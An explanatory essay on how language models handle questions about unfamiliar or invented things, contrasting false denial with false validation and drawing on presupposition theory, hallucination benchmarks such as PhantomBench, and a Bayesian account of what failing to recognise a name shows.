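# Claims an AI model cannot verify: when to deny, accept or suspend judgement

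## Two errors and three possible answers

Users often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about things the models have no record of, such as a paper, a product, a news event or a star. Some of these things are real but new or obscure. Others do not exist, and the user has misremembered a name, repeated someone else's mistake or made the thing up as a test. A model can wrongly deny that a real thing exists or wrongly accept that a nonexistent one does, and measures against one mistake often produce more of the other.

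In one made-up case, a company starts selling a bicycle lamp called the Tarnwell 3, and a week later a user asks a chatbot whether it is bright enough for unlit roads. The chatbot replies that no such lamp exists and that the user probably means the Tarnwell 2. In another made-up case, a user invents a lamp, the Corrick 5, and asks how long its battery lasts. The chatbot replies that it lasts about nine hours on the middle setting.

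Both replies are wrong, though the chatbot had the same evidence each time: no record of the lamp, a name that sounds like a lamp, and an ordinary question. The difference is that the Tarnwell is on a shop shelf and the Corrick is not, which the chatbot cannot see. Karpowicz (2025) makes the general point in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that factual truth lies outside the model and that, in the worst case, no signal inside the model can certify it.

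The model has three answers open to it. It can accept the thing as real, deny that it exists, or suspend judgement.

| Answer | The thing is real | The thing is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct | **False validation** |
| Deny | **False denial** | Correct |
| Suspend | No false statement, but the user gets no confirmation | No false statement, but the user gets no clear warning |

False validation means treating an invented thing or a false claim as real, whether by saying so or by answering as if it were. Examples include the nine-hour battery and the chatbot answers that presented the invented disease bixonimania as real. False denial means saying that a real thing does not exist or that a true claim is false, as chatbots did when they denied the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Suspension means saying that one cannot tell whether the claim is true. An answer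 marked correct in the table can also be lucky. A chatbot that denied that the Corrick exists would be right, but it would have no better grounds than for denying the Tarnwell.

A little arithmetic shows why the two errors pull against each other. Suppose a model has no record of a thing and no other clue. Let *a*, *d* and *s* be the shares of such cases in which it accepts, denies and suspends, so that *a* + *d* + *s* = 1. Real and invented things look alike to the model, so the shares are the same for both. The rate of false validation among invented things is then *a*, the rate of false denial among real things is *d*, and

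*a* + *d* = 1 − *s*.

If the model never suspends judgement, the two error rates always add up to 1. Making it more sceptical, so that *a* falls from 0.7 to 0.2, raises *d* from 0.3 to 0.8. The sum falls only if the model sometimes suspends judgement. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out, but it would be useless.

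Usually the model has some clue, such as a faint memory or an odd name, which makes the trade-off less severe but doesn't remove it. Imagine 100 real lamps and 100 invented ones, and a model that calls a lamp real when the name seems familiar enough. With a low threshold, it accepts 80 of the real lamps and 30 of the invented ones, making 20 false denials and 30 false validations. With a higher threshold, it accepts 60 real lamps and 10 invented ones, making 40 false denials and 10 false validations. The higher threshold changed the model's bias, meaning how readily it says "real" whatever it is shown, but not its discrimination, meaning how well it tells real things from invented ones. Unless the model suspends judgement more often, it can reduce both errors together only by discriminating better, which requires more or better evidence, or better use of it.

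### Four sentences and what they commit the speaker to

"The Tarnwell exists" and "the Tarnwell does not exist" are claims about the world. One is true and the other is false, regardless of who is speaking or what they have read.

"I have no record of it" is a claim about the speaker's memory. It is true of both lamps, and it does not contradict a user who has the Tarnwell on the desk. To conclude that "it does not exist", the speaker must also assume that a record would be there if the thing were real. That assumption is safe for a European country of forty million people but plainly false for a lamp that went on sale last week, and the chatbot in the example relied on it anyway.

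"I cannot confirm it" is a claim about what the speaker can check. It can be true even where there is a record. For example, a model may have picked up a rumour that the Tarnwell 3 was coming but have no way to find out whether the company released it. The claim can be false if the model has a working search tool and has not tried it.

Speakers can commit themselves to something's existence without stating it, through presupposition, which is what a sentence or question takes for granted. "When was X founded?" presupposes that X exists, and a reply that gives a year accepts this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), names and descriptions of the form "the so-and-so" presuppose that the thing exists, and this presupposition typically survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" still suggests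 that there is a knave and that somebody stole the tarts. So a user who asks whether the Corrick 5 is waterproof and is told "no, it isn't" has received a false validation, because the answer still presupposes that the Corrick 5 exists.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a sentence. Bertrand Russell held that "the King of France is bald" is false because it includes the false claim that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that such a sentence can lack a truth value. On either view, answering only yes or no when asked whether the lamp is waterproof leaves the user believing that the lamp exists.

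### What "no record" means for a language model

A shop assistant who has no record of a lamp has checked a catalogue, but a language model has no catalogue to check. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training as predicting the next word, over and over. Given the opening "Instead of turning left, she turned", an untrained model produces almost anything. Training adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, until the model produces likely words such as "right" or "around". OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of its training text, and compares the model to a teacher who can explain a subject after long study without reciting the books.

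Knowledge of this kind comes in degrees. A lamp that thousands of pages discuss leaves a strong trace in the weights, while a lamp on a single page may leave next to none. When a model answers "I have no record of it", it has not looked anything up, and it may be wrong, since the training text may have included the lamp's own product page. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that in the first and largest stage of training, no statement is labelled "true" or "false", and the model sees only examples of fluent language. Such training can teach a model to produce a fluent sentence about the Corrick's battery whether or not it is true.

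A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data cover little or nothing. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) describes it as a boundary beyond which a model cannot give accurate information without consulting outside sources. No single date marks this boundary exactly, partly because developers train a model in several stages, and the data for each stage may end at a different time. Some developers therefore publish two dates. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the date the model's training data end and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the reliable cutoff is February 2025. For Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026, both dates are June 2026. A lamp that went on sale in August 2026 was therefore already in the shops when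 Fable 5.1 came out, but it went on sale after the model's training data ended.

Many people would call both chatbot replies hallucinations, but the word has competing definitions. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which covers both the denial of the Tarnwell and the Corrick's battery life. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, and treats factual error as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a model with a training cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the Paris games of 2024, but the paper does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. The paper does count a model's description of the book collections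 at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

Inventing a battery life for the Corrick is a hallucination under both definitions. Denying that the Tarnwell exists is false but doesn't conflict with anything in the training data, so a count of hallucinations using Bang and colleagues' definition could miss all false denials of new things.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred statements and eighty are true, it is well calibrated at that level. But a model can be well calibrated without knowing which claims are true. If it gave every unfamiliar lamp a 50% chance of being real, and half of them were, it would be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell a Tarnwell from a Corrick. Kalai and colleagues make a similar observation about a more technical measure. They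 take all the texts to which a model assigns a probability above some threshold, and compare the total probability the model gives them with their true share of the language it learned from. A model that knows nothing of the language can get a perfect score by spreading its probability evenly over every possible text.

### Suspension, abstention and changing the subject

Suspending judgement is more than having no opinion. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) asks whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Before reading the question, most of her readers neither believed nor disbelieved that her mother was a juror, but they had not suspended judgement either. Friedman then imagines two readers who consider the question. Reader A sees that he has no evidence and settles on not knowing. Reader B begins to think about it, but the plumber calls and he forgets the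 question. Only A has suspended judgement, which for Friedman is a settled attitude of indecision.

This difference also applies to models' answers, whether or not models have attitudes. A chatbot that answers the Tarnwell question with general advice about lamp brightness has done what reader B did. It hasn't suspended judgement on whether the lamp exists, because it never addressed that question, and the user may well read the advice as acceptance.

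Researchers who test models usually measure abstention, the broader behaviour of not giving the requested answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes both replies that refute the query and replies that decline for lack of knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that models should not answer directly, similarly instructs its grading model to count both "I don't know" and pointing out a problem in the question as abstention.

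Many tests therefore give "there is no Corrick 5" and "I can't tell whether there is a Corrick 5" the same mark. This does little harm with the Corrick, but with the Tarnwell, denying that the lamp exists is false, while saying "I can't tell" is true. A model that denied the existence of every lamp it had never heard of would get full marks on a test made up only of invented lamps.

Two measures in *HalluLens* are close to the errors in the table but do not match them exactly. "False acceptance", giving information about a thing that does not exist, is a form of false validation. "False refusal", claiming not to know an answer that is in the model's training data, is a needless suspension of judgement rather than a denial.

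A model can also suspend judgement on too much. Karpowicz imagines a model that knows two countries were in talks in February 2025 and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but does not know the outcome. Asked about the outcome, it could invent a 15% cut in tariffs. It could say only that it has no information about the outcome, which is true but leaves out what it does know. It could say that it is not certain about any aspect of the talks, which is untrue. Or it could report the talks and the aim, and say that it does not know how they ended. In this last reply, the model accepts one part of the story and suspends judgement on another. A question about an unfamiliar product can often be divided in the same way, because the AI knows the maker but not the model number.

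### Claims this model cannot check, and claims nobody can

"I cannot tell" may mean that the model doesn't know or that nobody could. Wen and colleagues distinguish questions that no human or model could answer from those that a particular model can't answer confidently. The question about the Tarnwell is of the second kind, because the maker's website would answer it and the user could find the answer by turning the box over. Whether it rained on a particular village on a particular day in the year 900 may be a question of the first kind, if no surviving evidence can answer it.

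In *Being Neutral*, McGrath makes a related distinction between "suspension", which is putting off judgement, and "agnosticism", which is being neutral on the evidence one has now, whether or not more is coming. In one of his cases, a patient has spots on the skin that are probably harmless, and a test will give a definitive answer in a few days. The patient has good reason to put off judgement until then. Both attitudes count as suspension in the table's wider sense, but they call for different replies. Someone who is putting off judgement can say what would settle the question. In the lamp case, saying this is the most useful thing a chatbot without a search tool can do.

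"Nobody knows" needs more care than "I don't know" because it is a claim about the world, not just the speaker. A chronicle that mentions the rain may sit unread in an archive, and a problem that was open at a model's cutoff may have been solved by the time a user asks. Inferring "nobody knows" from "I don't know" requires the premise that the model would have a record of the answer if anyone had found it. Inferring "it does not exist" from "I have no record of it" requires the same kind of premise.

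The Corrick 5 falls between the two kinds. A single observation can prove that a lamp exists, but not that it doesn't. The user who made up the name knows that there is no such lamp. Everyone else, including the chatbot, can only search for it, and how much a failed search proves depends on where they looked.

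## Noticing what a question takes for granted

"What is the Corrick 5?" presupposes that the lamp exists, so a model can deny that it exists only by objecting to the question instead of answering it. If the question were "Does the Corrick 5 exist?", the model could answer "no".

People accept most presuppositions without question. If a colleague mentions that her sister is picking her up at six, a listener who didn't know she had a sister concludes that she does. Linguists call this accommodation. It usually works, because what people presuppose about their own lives is usually true. It usually works for chatbots too, because most users who ask what something is have come across it somewhere. But when a user asks about an invented name, accommodation produces false validation. The user presupposes that the thing exists, the model adds a plausible description, and nobody has checked whether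 it exists.

Training probably strengthens the tendency. In ordinary text, an explanation follows "What is X?" far more often than a remark that X does not exist. Developers then train models to do what users ask, and describing X does that better than objecting to the question. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a large test of models on invented names, cites earlier work in which models optimised for helpfulness avoided refusing even when a question had no answer.

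An example in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows how narrow a model's checking can be. A problem about 14 items gives no price. When the question asks for the total in dollars "given that" Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the total can't be determined from the information given. When the question instead says "given that" Jones sells each item for $3, a figure the researchers made up, the model answers $42 without questioning the price. This isn't clearly a mistake, since "given that" can mean "suppose that". In other problems, though, models sometimes wrote that the source passage stated the invented fact, which no reading of "given that" justifies. A question about the Corrick's battery life resembles the question with the invented price, because nothing seems to be missing from it.

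### An early test with invented names

In 2025, Bang and colleagues measured how often 13 models accepted invented things as real. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, by mixing words from real names, and checked them against databases of species and drugs. They also had language models brainstorm names of businesses, events and products, and kept 1,950 that a web search did not find. Their prompts, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?", were worded as if the thing existed.

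Mistral 7B, a small French model, accepted 94.7% of the mixed names and 78.0% of the brainstormed ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 65.9% and 18.7%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accepted only 11.5% and 2.3%. All 13 models accepted the invented species and medicines more often than the invented shops, events and products.

Some of the low rates of accepting invented names reflect a general reluctance to answer. Google's Gemma models refused to give information about any medicines, real or invented. In another part of the same benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of questions that Wikipedia answers, while GPT-4o declined 4.1%. But reluctance does not explain every difference. Qwen 2.5 14B declined fewer of the Wikipedia questions than Gemma 2 27B (15.9% against 19.2%), yet it also accepted fewer invented names on average (29.6% against 41.0%).

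The prompts presupposed that each thing existed, so the results can't show whether a model would have rejected *Penapis lusitanica* if someone had asked whether it existed.

### PhantomBench

In a test published in June 2026, Jung and Gonen ask about the same invented names in both ways. The test contains 62,411 names: 36,901 terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 entities, such as festivals, elections, accidents and songs.

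To invent terms, they collected words from real terms and blended some words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words of a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To invent entities, they took phrases that recur in real names, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", and added rarer words from the same category, producing "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human".

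Jung and Gonen searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) from web pages, books, academic papers and code, and discarded any that appeared there even once. This filter treats a missing record as proof of nonexistence, the same inference that went wrong with the Tarnwell. They acknowledge that some of the remaining names may belong to real things that Dolma missed or that received their names after its 2023 cutoff.

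The questions covered existence ("Is there anything called X?"), meaning ("What does X refer to?"), date and place. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model and one of the 21 under test, classified each reply as abstaining or not. Four people also labelled 120 of the replies, and Gemini's labels matched theirs at least as well as theirs matched one another's. Replies counted as abstention if they denied that X exists, admitted ignorance, asked for context or suggested a similar name. Jung and Gonen call the share of remaining replies the hallucination rate, which for invented names is close to the rate of false validation. It may be a slight underestimate, because they also count replies such as "X is not something that was released at a certain point" as abstention, although these accept that X exists and only decline to give a date.

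Six widely used models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they treated 16.2% of the invented names as real when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Each of the 17 sources of names has equal weight in these averages, so the medical terms do not dominate. Results varied widely between models. Over all four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B treated the names as real 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time.

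Jung and Gonen tested more models on two smaller sets, one of 1,060 terms and one of 1,200 entities. The table shows the percentage of invented names that some of the models treated as real.

| Model | Terms, asked if they exist | Terms, asked what they mean | Entities, asked if they exist | Entities, asked what they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 8.0 | 23.9 |
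| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected nearly all the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained more than a third of them when asked what they meant. It accepted about three in ten invented entities, such as festivals and accidents, with either kind of question, so asking directly did not help there.

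Presupposition can't be the whole explanation for the gap. "When was X first introduced?" presupposes that X exists as firmly as "What does X mean?" does, but the six models answered as if the term were real for only 22.0% of the questions about dates and 28.7% of those about places. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for 1.4% of the invented names, compared with the 10.0% it accepted when asked whether they existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places require a specific answer, while questions about meaning leave more room for a plausible one. Models also did worse when asked about a term's origin, its uses or its relation to other terms, which leave similar room.

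Readers can work out what some invented terms would mean. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the names in the collection, would be a skin inflammation connected with the drug levamisole. A model can explain the phrase this way without making anything up, but it makes an error if it presents the phrase as an established diagnosis.

### Larger models and reasoning models

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally did better up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but the 32-billion version did worse. Compared with the 8-billion version, Llama 3 70B accepted slightly fewer invented terms when asked whether they existed, but nearly twice as many when asked what they meant. A larger model may have more material for building a convincing explanation, though the experiment doesn't test this.

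Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had some of the widest gaps. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B accepted 4.1% of the terms when asked whether they existed and 54.8% when asked what they meant. Medium effort lowered the second figure to 41.0%, but the rates cover only finished replies. At medium effort, the model finished four fifths of its replies about the meaning of terms and only a quarter of those about places. At high effort, it finished so few that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

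Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, accepted 47.2% of invented medical terms, while the general model accepted 90.1%. BioMistral, another medical model, and SaulLM, a legal one, each did worse than the general model it came from.

### Real names, rare names and faulty abstentions

To check that models were not rejecting everything, Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most of the models abstained much less often on these. But the three that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real concepts. Part of their advantage therefore comes from a general tendency to abstain rather than an ability to tell real concepts from invented ones. Some abstentions on real concepts are not failures, because the question doesn't suit the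 concept. A model asked where nuclear chemistry "took place" can point out that the question has no answer without denying that the field exists.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes the opposite bias in a model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as those about the properties of nonexistent things, and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. The low refusal rate is not a strength, given how many unanswerable questions the model also answered.

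Rare names are more troubling. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on real ones that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma, across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The two rates had a correlation of 0.755, while the correlation between invented and common concepts was 0.322. They conclude that researchers can use invented names in place of rare ones to study how models handle obscure subjects. The correlation shows that the two rates tended to rise and fall together, not that they were equal, but it suggests that a change which makes a model abstain more on invented names will often make it abstain more on obscure real ones. If the model abstains by denying that the concepts exist, it will make more false denials.

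Abstentions can also contain new errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 (17.2% of all 64) included information that was false or concerned something that did not exist. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

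### Newer models

All 21 models in PhantomBench are older than the best ones in use at the end of 2026. Many products now also search the web before answering, and Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helped with invented names.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar comparison on newer models. Anthropic asked each model about false premises directly ("Does X exist?") and indirectly ("How is X usually applied?"), and measured how often it rejected the same premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 results, gives 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed to reject about one premise in five at least once. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first and Mythos 5 second, both ahead of Mythos Preview.

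Anthropic calls it dishonest for a model to reject a premise when asked about it directly but go along with it when the user presupposes it, because the model is accepting something it knows to be false. That is fair when the model does know. But when a name is unfamiliar, the model's "no" to the direct question may be little more than a guess, and the inconsistency then shows that the wording of the question determined the answer. The score also counts only rejected false premises, so it doesn't measure how often a model rejects true ones.

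Results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense prompts, also suggest improvement. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted such prompts at least half the time, and that late that year Claude models began to push back on more than 70%. Invented frameworks with plausible names are only one of the 13 kinds of nonsense in *BullshitBench v2*, so these results are weaker evidence about existence claims in particular. But newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

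### Claims buried in a task

PhantomBench's questions are about the invented thing itself, but users often mention a thing in passing while asking for something else, which makes the implied claim that it exists easier to miss. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false premises, each once in a short question and once in a writing task. When a short question asked about the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that customers first received the car in 2012. When asked to cover the same point in a literature review, in formal prose and without adding anything to the outline, it wrote about the car's public debut in 2008.

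OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises in short questions but only 10.0% inside tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%. The drop is probably smaller for a single request, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise and appear to have counted a premise as uncorrected if the model complied with any version. In a separate run with one full set of task instructions, GPT-5.1 went along completely with 30.0% of the premises and Sonnet 4.5 with 4.0%. The instructions also discouraged extra comments, so the models were partly following instructions when they left premises uncorrected.

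Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, did worst on invented product versions. When a task took such a version for granted, as in a request to explain the advantages of "Gemini 4.5" over "GPT-6.5", the model fully accepted it 68.4% of the time, compared with 28.2% when the task credited an achievement to the wrong person. Programmers run a similar risk when they ask for code that uses an invented library. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on such requests.

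Chen and colleagues argue that the model still registers the error. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of the false claim was almost identical in both settings, and the words were about equally surprising to the model. This is good evidence that the model processed the claim in both settings, but weaker evidence that it recognised the claim as false while writing, since people and programs can find a statement surprising without rejecting it.

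Assumed claims are even harder to notice in medical cases. A doctor may describe a patient's age, symptoms, drugs and test results and then ask about treatment, so an invented test result is one detail among twenty. In 2025, Omar and colleagues planted invented details in clinical cases, and the title of their paper in *Communications Medicine* calls language models "highly vulnerable" to such attacks. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the set-up as unlike real practice because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. The objection has some force regarding how often this happens, but a misspelt drug or a misremembered test puts the same kind of detail into a case without any intent to deceive.

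A later study, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, shows the model an authentic guideline and an altered one for each of 500 clinical cases and asks which is more trustworthy. Because one of each pair is authentic, a model can't succeed by distrusting everything. The study measures whether a model can judge a claim when asked to, which is a different skill from noticing that there is a claim to judge.

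### Restating the question

The gap between direct and indirect questions suggests a simple procedure for a model, or for a person answering in its place:

1. Find the names and descriptions that the question relies on, including those in the background.
2. Restate each as a bare existence claim, such as "There is a bicycle lamp called the Corrick 5."
3. Judge that claim separately from the task, and accept it, deny it or suspend judgement.
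4. Return to the original question and answer as much of it as the judgement supports.

One question can take several claims for granted. "Why did the maker recall the Corrick 5 in March?" presupposes that the lamp exists, that its maker recalled it, and that the recall happened in March. A model that finds one of these claims doubtful should not reject the rest, since the lamp may be real even if the recall is invented or only the month is wrong.

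Restating a premise works better as a separate step than as another line in a crowded prompt. Chen and colleagues took 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in short questions but accepted inside tasks. Adding a written instruction to the tasks led the model to correct only about a fifth of them. In a separate step, the model could consider "There is a lamp called the Corrick 5" without the task's word limit and request for no comments.

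The restatement also has to name the doubtful claim. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of them with false presuppositions, and asked models directly whether each question was sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84, so it accepted nearly all of them. Many of the false presuppositions were real people's mistakes, which may be harder to spot than an invented name. A general request to check the question also leaves the model to find the doubtful claim by itself.

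A model can misjudge even a well-formed existence claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted 29.3% of the invented entities as real. A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it answers "no" whenever a name is unfamiliar, it could follow all four steps and still deny that the Tarnwell exists.

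## Judging what an unfamiliar name shows

Once a model has restated a question as "There is a bicycle lamp called the Corrick 5", its only evidence may be that it doesn't recognise the name. If it concludes from this alone that no such lamp exists, it is making an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence for a claim as proof that the claim is false. But some arguments of this form are good. For example, someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely assume it is still standing.

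The philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote about this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Silence is evidence against a claim only if one would probably have heard about it had it been true. The Eiffel Tower example is Goldberg's own, from a column in the Illinois Times. The column also describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard. Poverty had fallen, but newspapers had given the change little space, so his argument had no force.

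### What makes silence informative

*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a philosophy paper, sets out Goldberg's five conditions using the case of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the rumour because the newspapers would have reported it if it were true. The table applies the same conditions to a language model asked about a lamp.

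| Condition | Victoria and the war | A language model and a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports on such things | Newspapers report wars | Shops and reviewers describe lamps |
| They do so reliably | They would not miss this one | Many lamps get one product page and no reviews |
| Enough time has passed | An hour is plenty | Someone must have written about the lamp before the training data end |
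| No report has arrived | She has seen none | The model knows only that it recalls none |
| A report would have arrived | Her internet connection works | The page must be in the training data and have left a usable trace |

In the lamp case, any of the last four conditions can fail without the model noticing. The paper describes a similar human case, in which Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, overhears a colleague telling someone that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. He dismisses this because he believes he would have read about it. In the example, the police do behave this way, but Jim's newspapers don't reliably report it. Jim reasons exactly as Victoria does. Their cases differ in what the newspapers cover, which Jim has misjudged.

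### How people draw the inference

Psychologists call this the lack-of-knowledge inference. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) trace the term to earlier work by Collins and others. They asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was certain he hadn't, and explained, "It's not something that one would forget."

In their first experiment, 14 students rated how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had ever seen a robin. In some versions, they were also told that she did not remember seeing one. Across ten such scenarios, being told that the person did not remember lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. This information mattered more when the person was an expert, such as a niece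 who knew a lot about birds. The average was −1.46 when an expert could not remember and −0.10, close to neutral, when a novice could not.

The students' ratings fell most for memorable things. Without information about memory, they thought someone was much more likely to have encountered a memorable thing, such as a robin, than a less memorable one, such as a wren (2.39 against 0.12). When the person remembered neither, the order reversed, with −0.97 for the memorable things and −0.59 for the others. The students seem to have reasoned that someone who had encountered a robin would remember it, but might have forgotten a wren.

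These students were told who the expert was. A second experiment tested whether people judge expertise by how many similar things someone can recall. If they do, failing to remember a robin should count for more from someone who remembers five other kinds of bird than from someone who remembers two. Instead, a missing memory lowered the ratings less when the person remembered five things (from 1.81 to 1.18) than when they remembered two (from 1.66 to 0.34). Gentner and Collins suspect that the longer lists drew attention to how much the person had experienced rather than how much they knew. The experiment left open how people judge their own expertise, and a model has the same problem, because being able to describe fifty bicycle lamps does not establish that it would know another one.

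### A formula for silence

Three numbers determine how much a failure to recognise something shows:

- *p* is the probability that the thing exists, given everything except whether the model recognises it.
- *r* is the share of real things of this kind that the model recognises.
- *f* is the share of invented things of this kind that it wrongly recognises.

The recognition rate *r* measures what share of things of a given kind the model would remember if they existed.

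Suppose users ask about 1,000 things, of which 900 are real, so that *p* = 0.9. If *r* = 0.3, the model fails to recognise 70% of the real things, which is 630. If *f* = 0.05, it fails to recognise 95% of the 100 invented ones, which is 95. Of the 725 things it doesn't recognise, 630 are real, or about 87%. With letters in place of numbers, this is Bayes' theorem:

P(exists | not recognised) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

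That calculation describes an obscure kind of thing, such as minor bicycle lamps. For a famous kind, such as large countries, *r* might be 0.99. The model then fails to recognise 9 of the 900 real things and the same 95 invented ones, so the chance that an unrecognised thing exists falls to 9/104, or about 0.09. For things that appeared after the model's training data end, *r* might be 0.05. The model then fails to recognise 855 real things and 95 invented ones, so the chance that an unrecognised thing exists is 0.9, the same as before the model failed to recognise it.

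For the newest things, *r* equals *f* because the model has read nothing about them. It can "recognise" the Tarnwell 3 or the Corrick 5 only by mistake, because they resemble something else, and it should make this mistake about equally often with both. Whether the model recognises such a name is therefore no evidence of whether the thing exists.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If the model fails to recognise a thing, the odds that it exists are multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). This factor is about 0.01 for famous things, 0.74 for obscure ones and 1 for the newest. Failure to recognise a name is therefore evidence against existence only when *r* is greater than *f*. If a tester builds invented names from such familiar parts that the model recognises them more often than real new products, failure to recognise a name becomes weak evidence that the thing is real.

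With *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the model would have to recognise more than 89% of the real things of a kind before failing to recognise a name meant that the thing was more likely not to exist than to exist. For the chance that it exists to fall below 5%, the model would have to recognise more than 99.4% of them.

Goldberg's conditions are all included in *r*. A model recognises a real lamp if someone wrote about it in time, the text reached the training data, and training left a usable trace. If these steps have chances of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, each given that the previous steps happened, then *r* is about 0.29. If any one of these chances is very small, *r* is small too.

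The formula also accounts for the robins and wrens. Suppose the niece had a 90% chance of having seen a robin and would remember it 95% of the time, and a 50% chance of having seen a wren and would remember it 30% of the time. If she has no false memories, her failure to remember leaves a 31% chance that she saw a robin and a 41% chance that she saw a wren, so the order reverses, as it did in the students' ratings.

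### Where the starting probability comes from

*p* is the share of the names people ask about that refer to something. It is usually much higher than the share of all possible names that do. Most names one could make up for a bicycle lamp belong to no lamp, but users mostly ask about things they have seen in a shop, read about or been told to buy.

A user's reason for asking matters as much as the name. Someone who wants to know how to open a lamp's battery compartment is probably holding the lamp. Someone who heard about the lamp from a friend may have the name slightly wrong, and someone who read about it in chatbot-written text may sincerely ask about a thing that never existed. A tester may have invented the name to sound real, and in a test made up only of invented names, the probability that the named thing exists is zero.

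The table shows how the starting probability changes the result, with *f* = 0.05 throughout. Each cell gives the chance that the thing exists, given that the model has failed to recognise it.

| Kind of thing | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous (*r* = 0.99) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Obscure (*r* = 0.3) | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| After the training data end (*r* = 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

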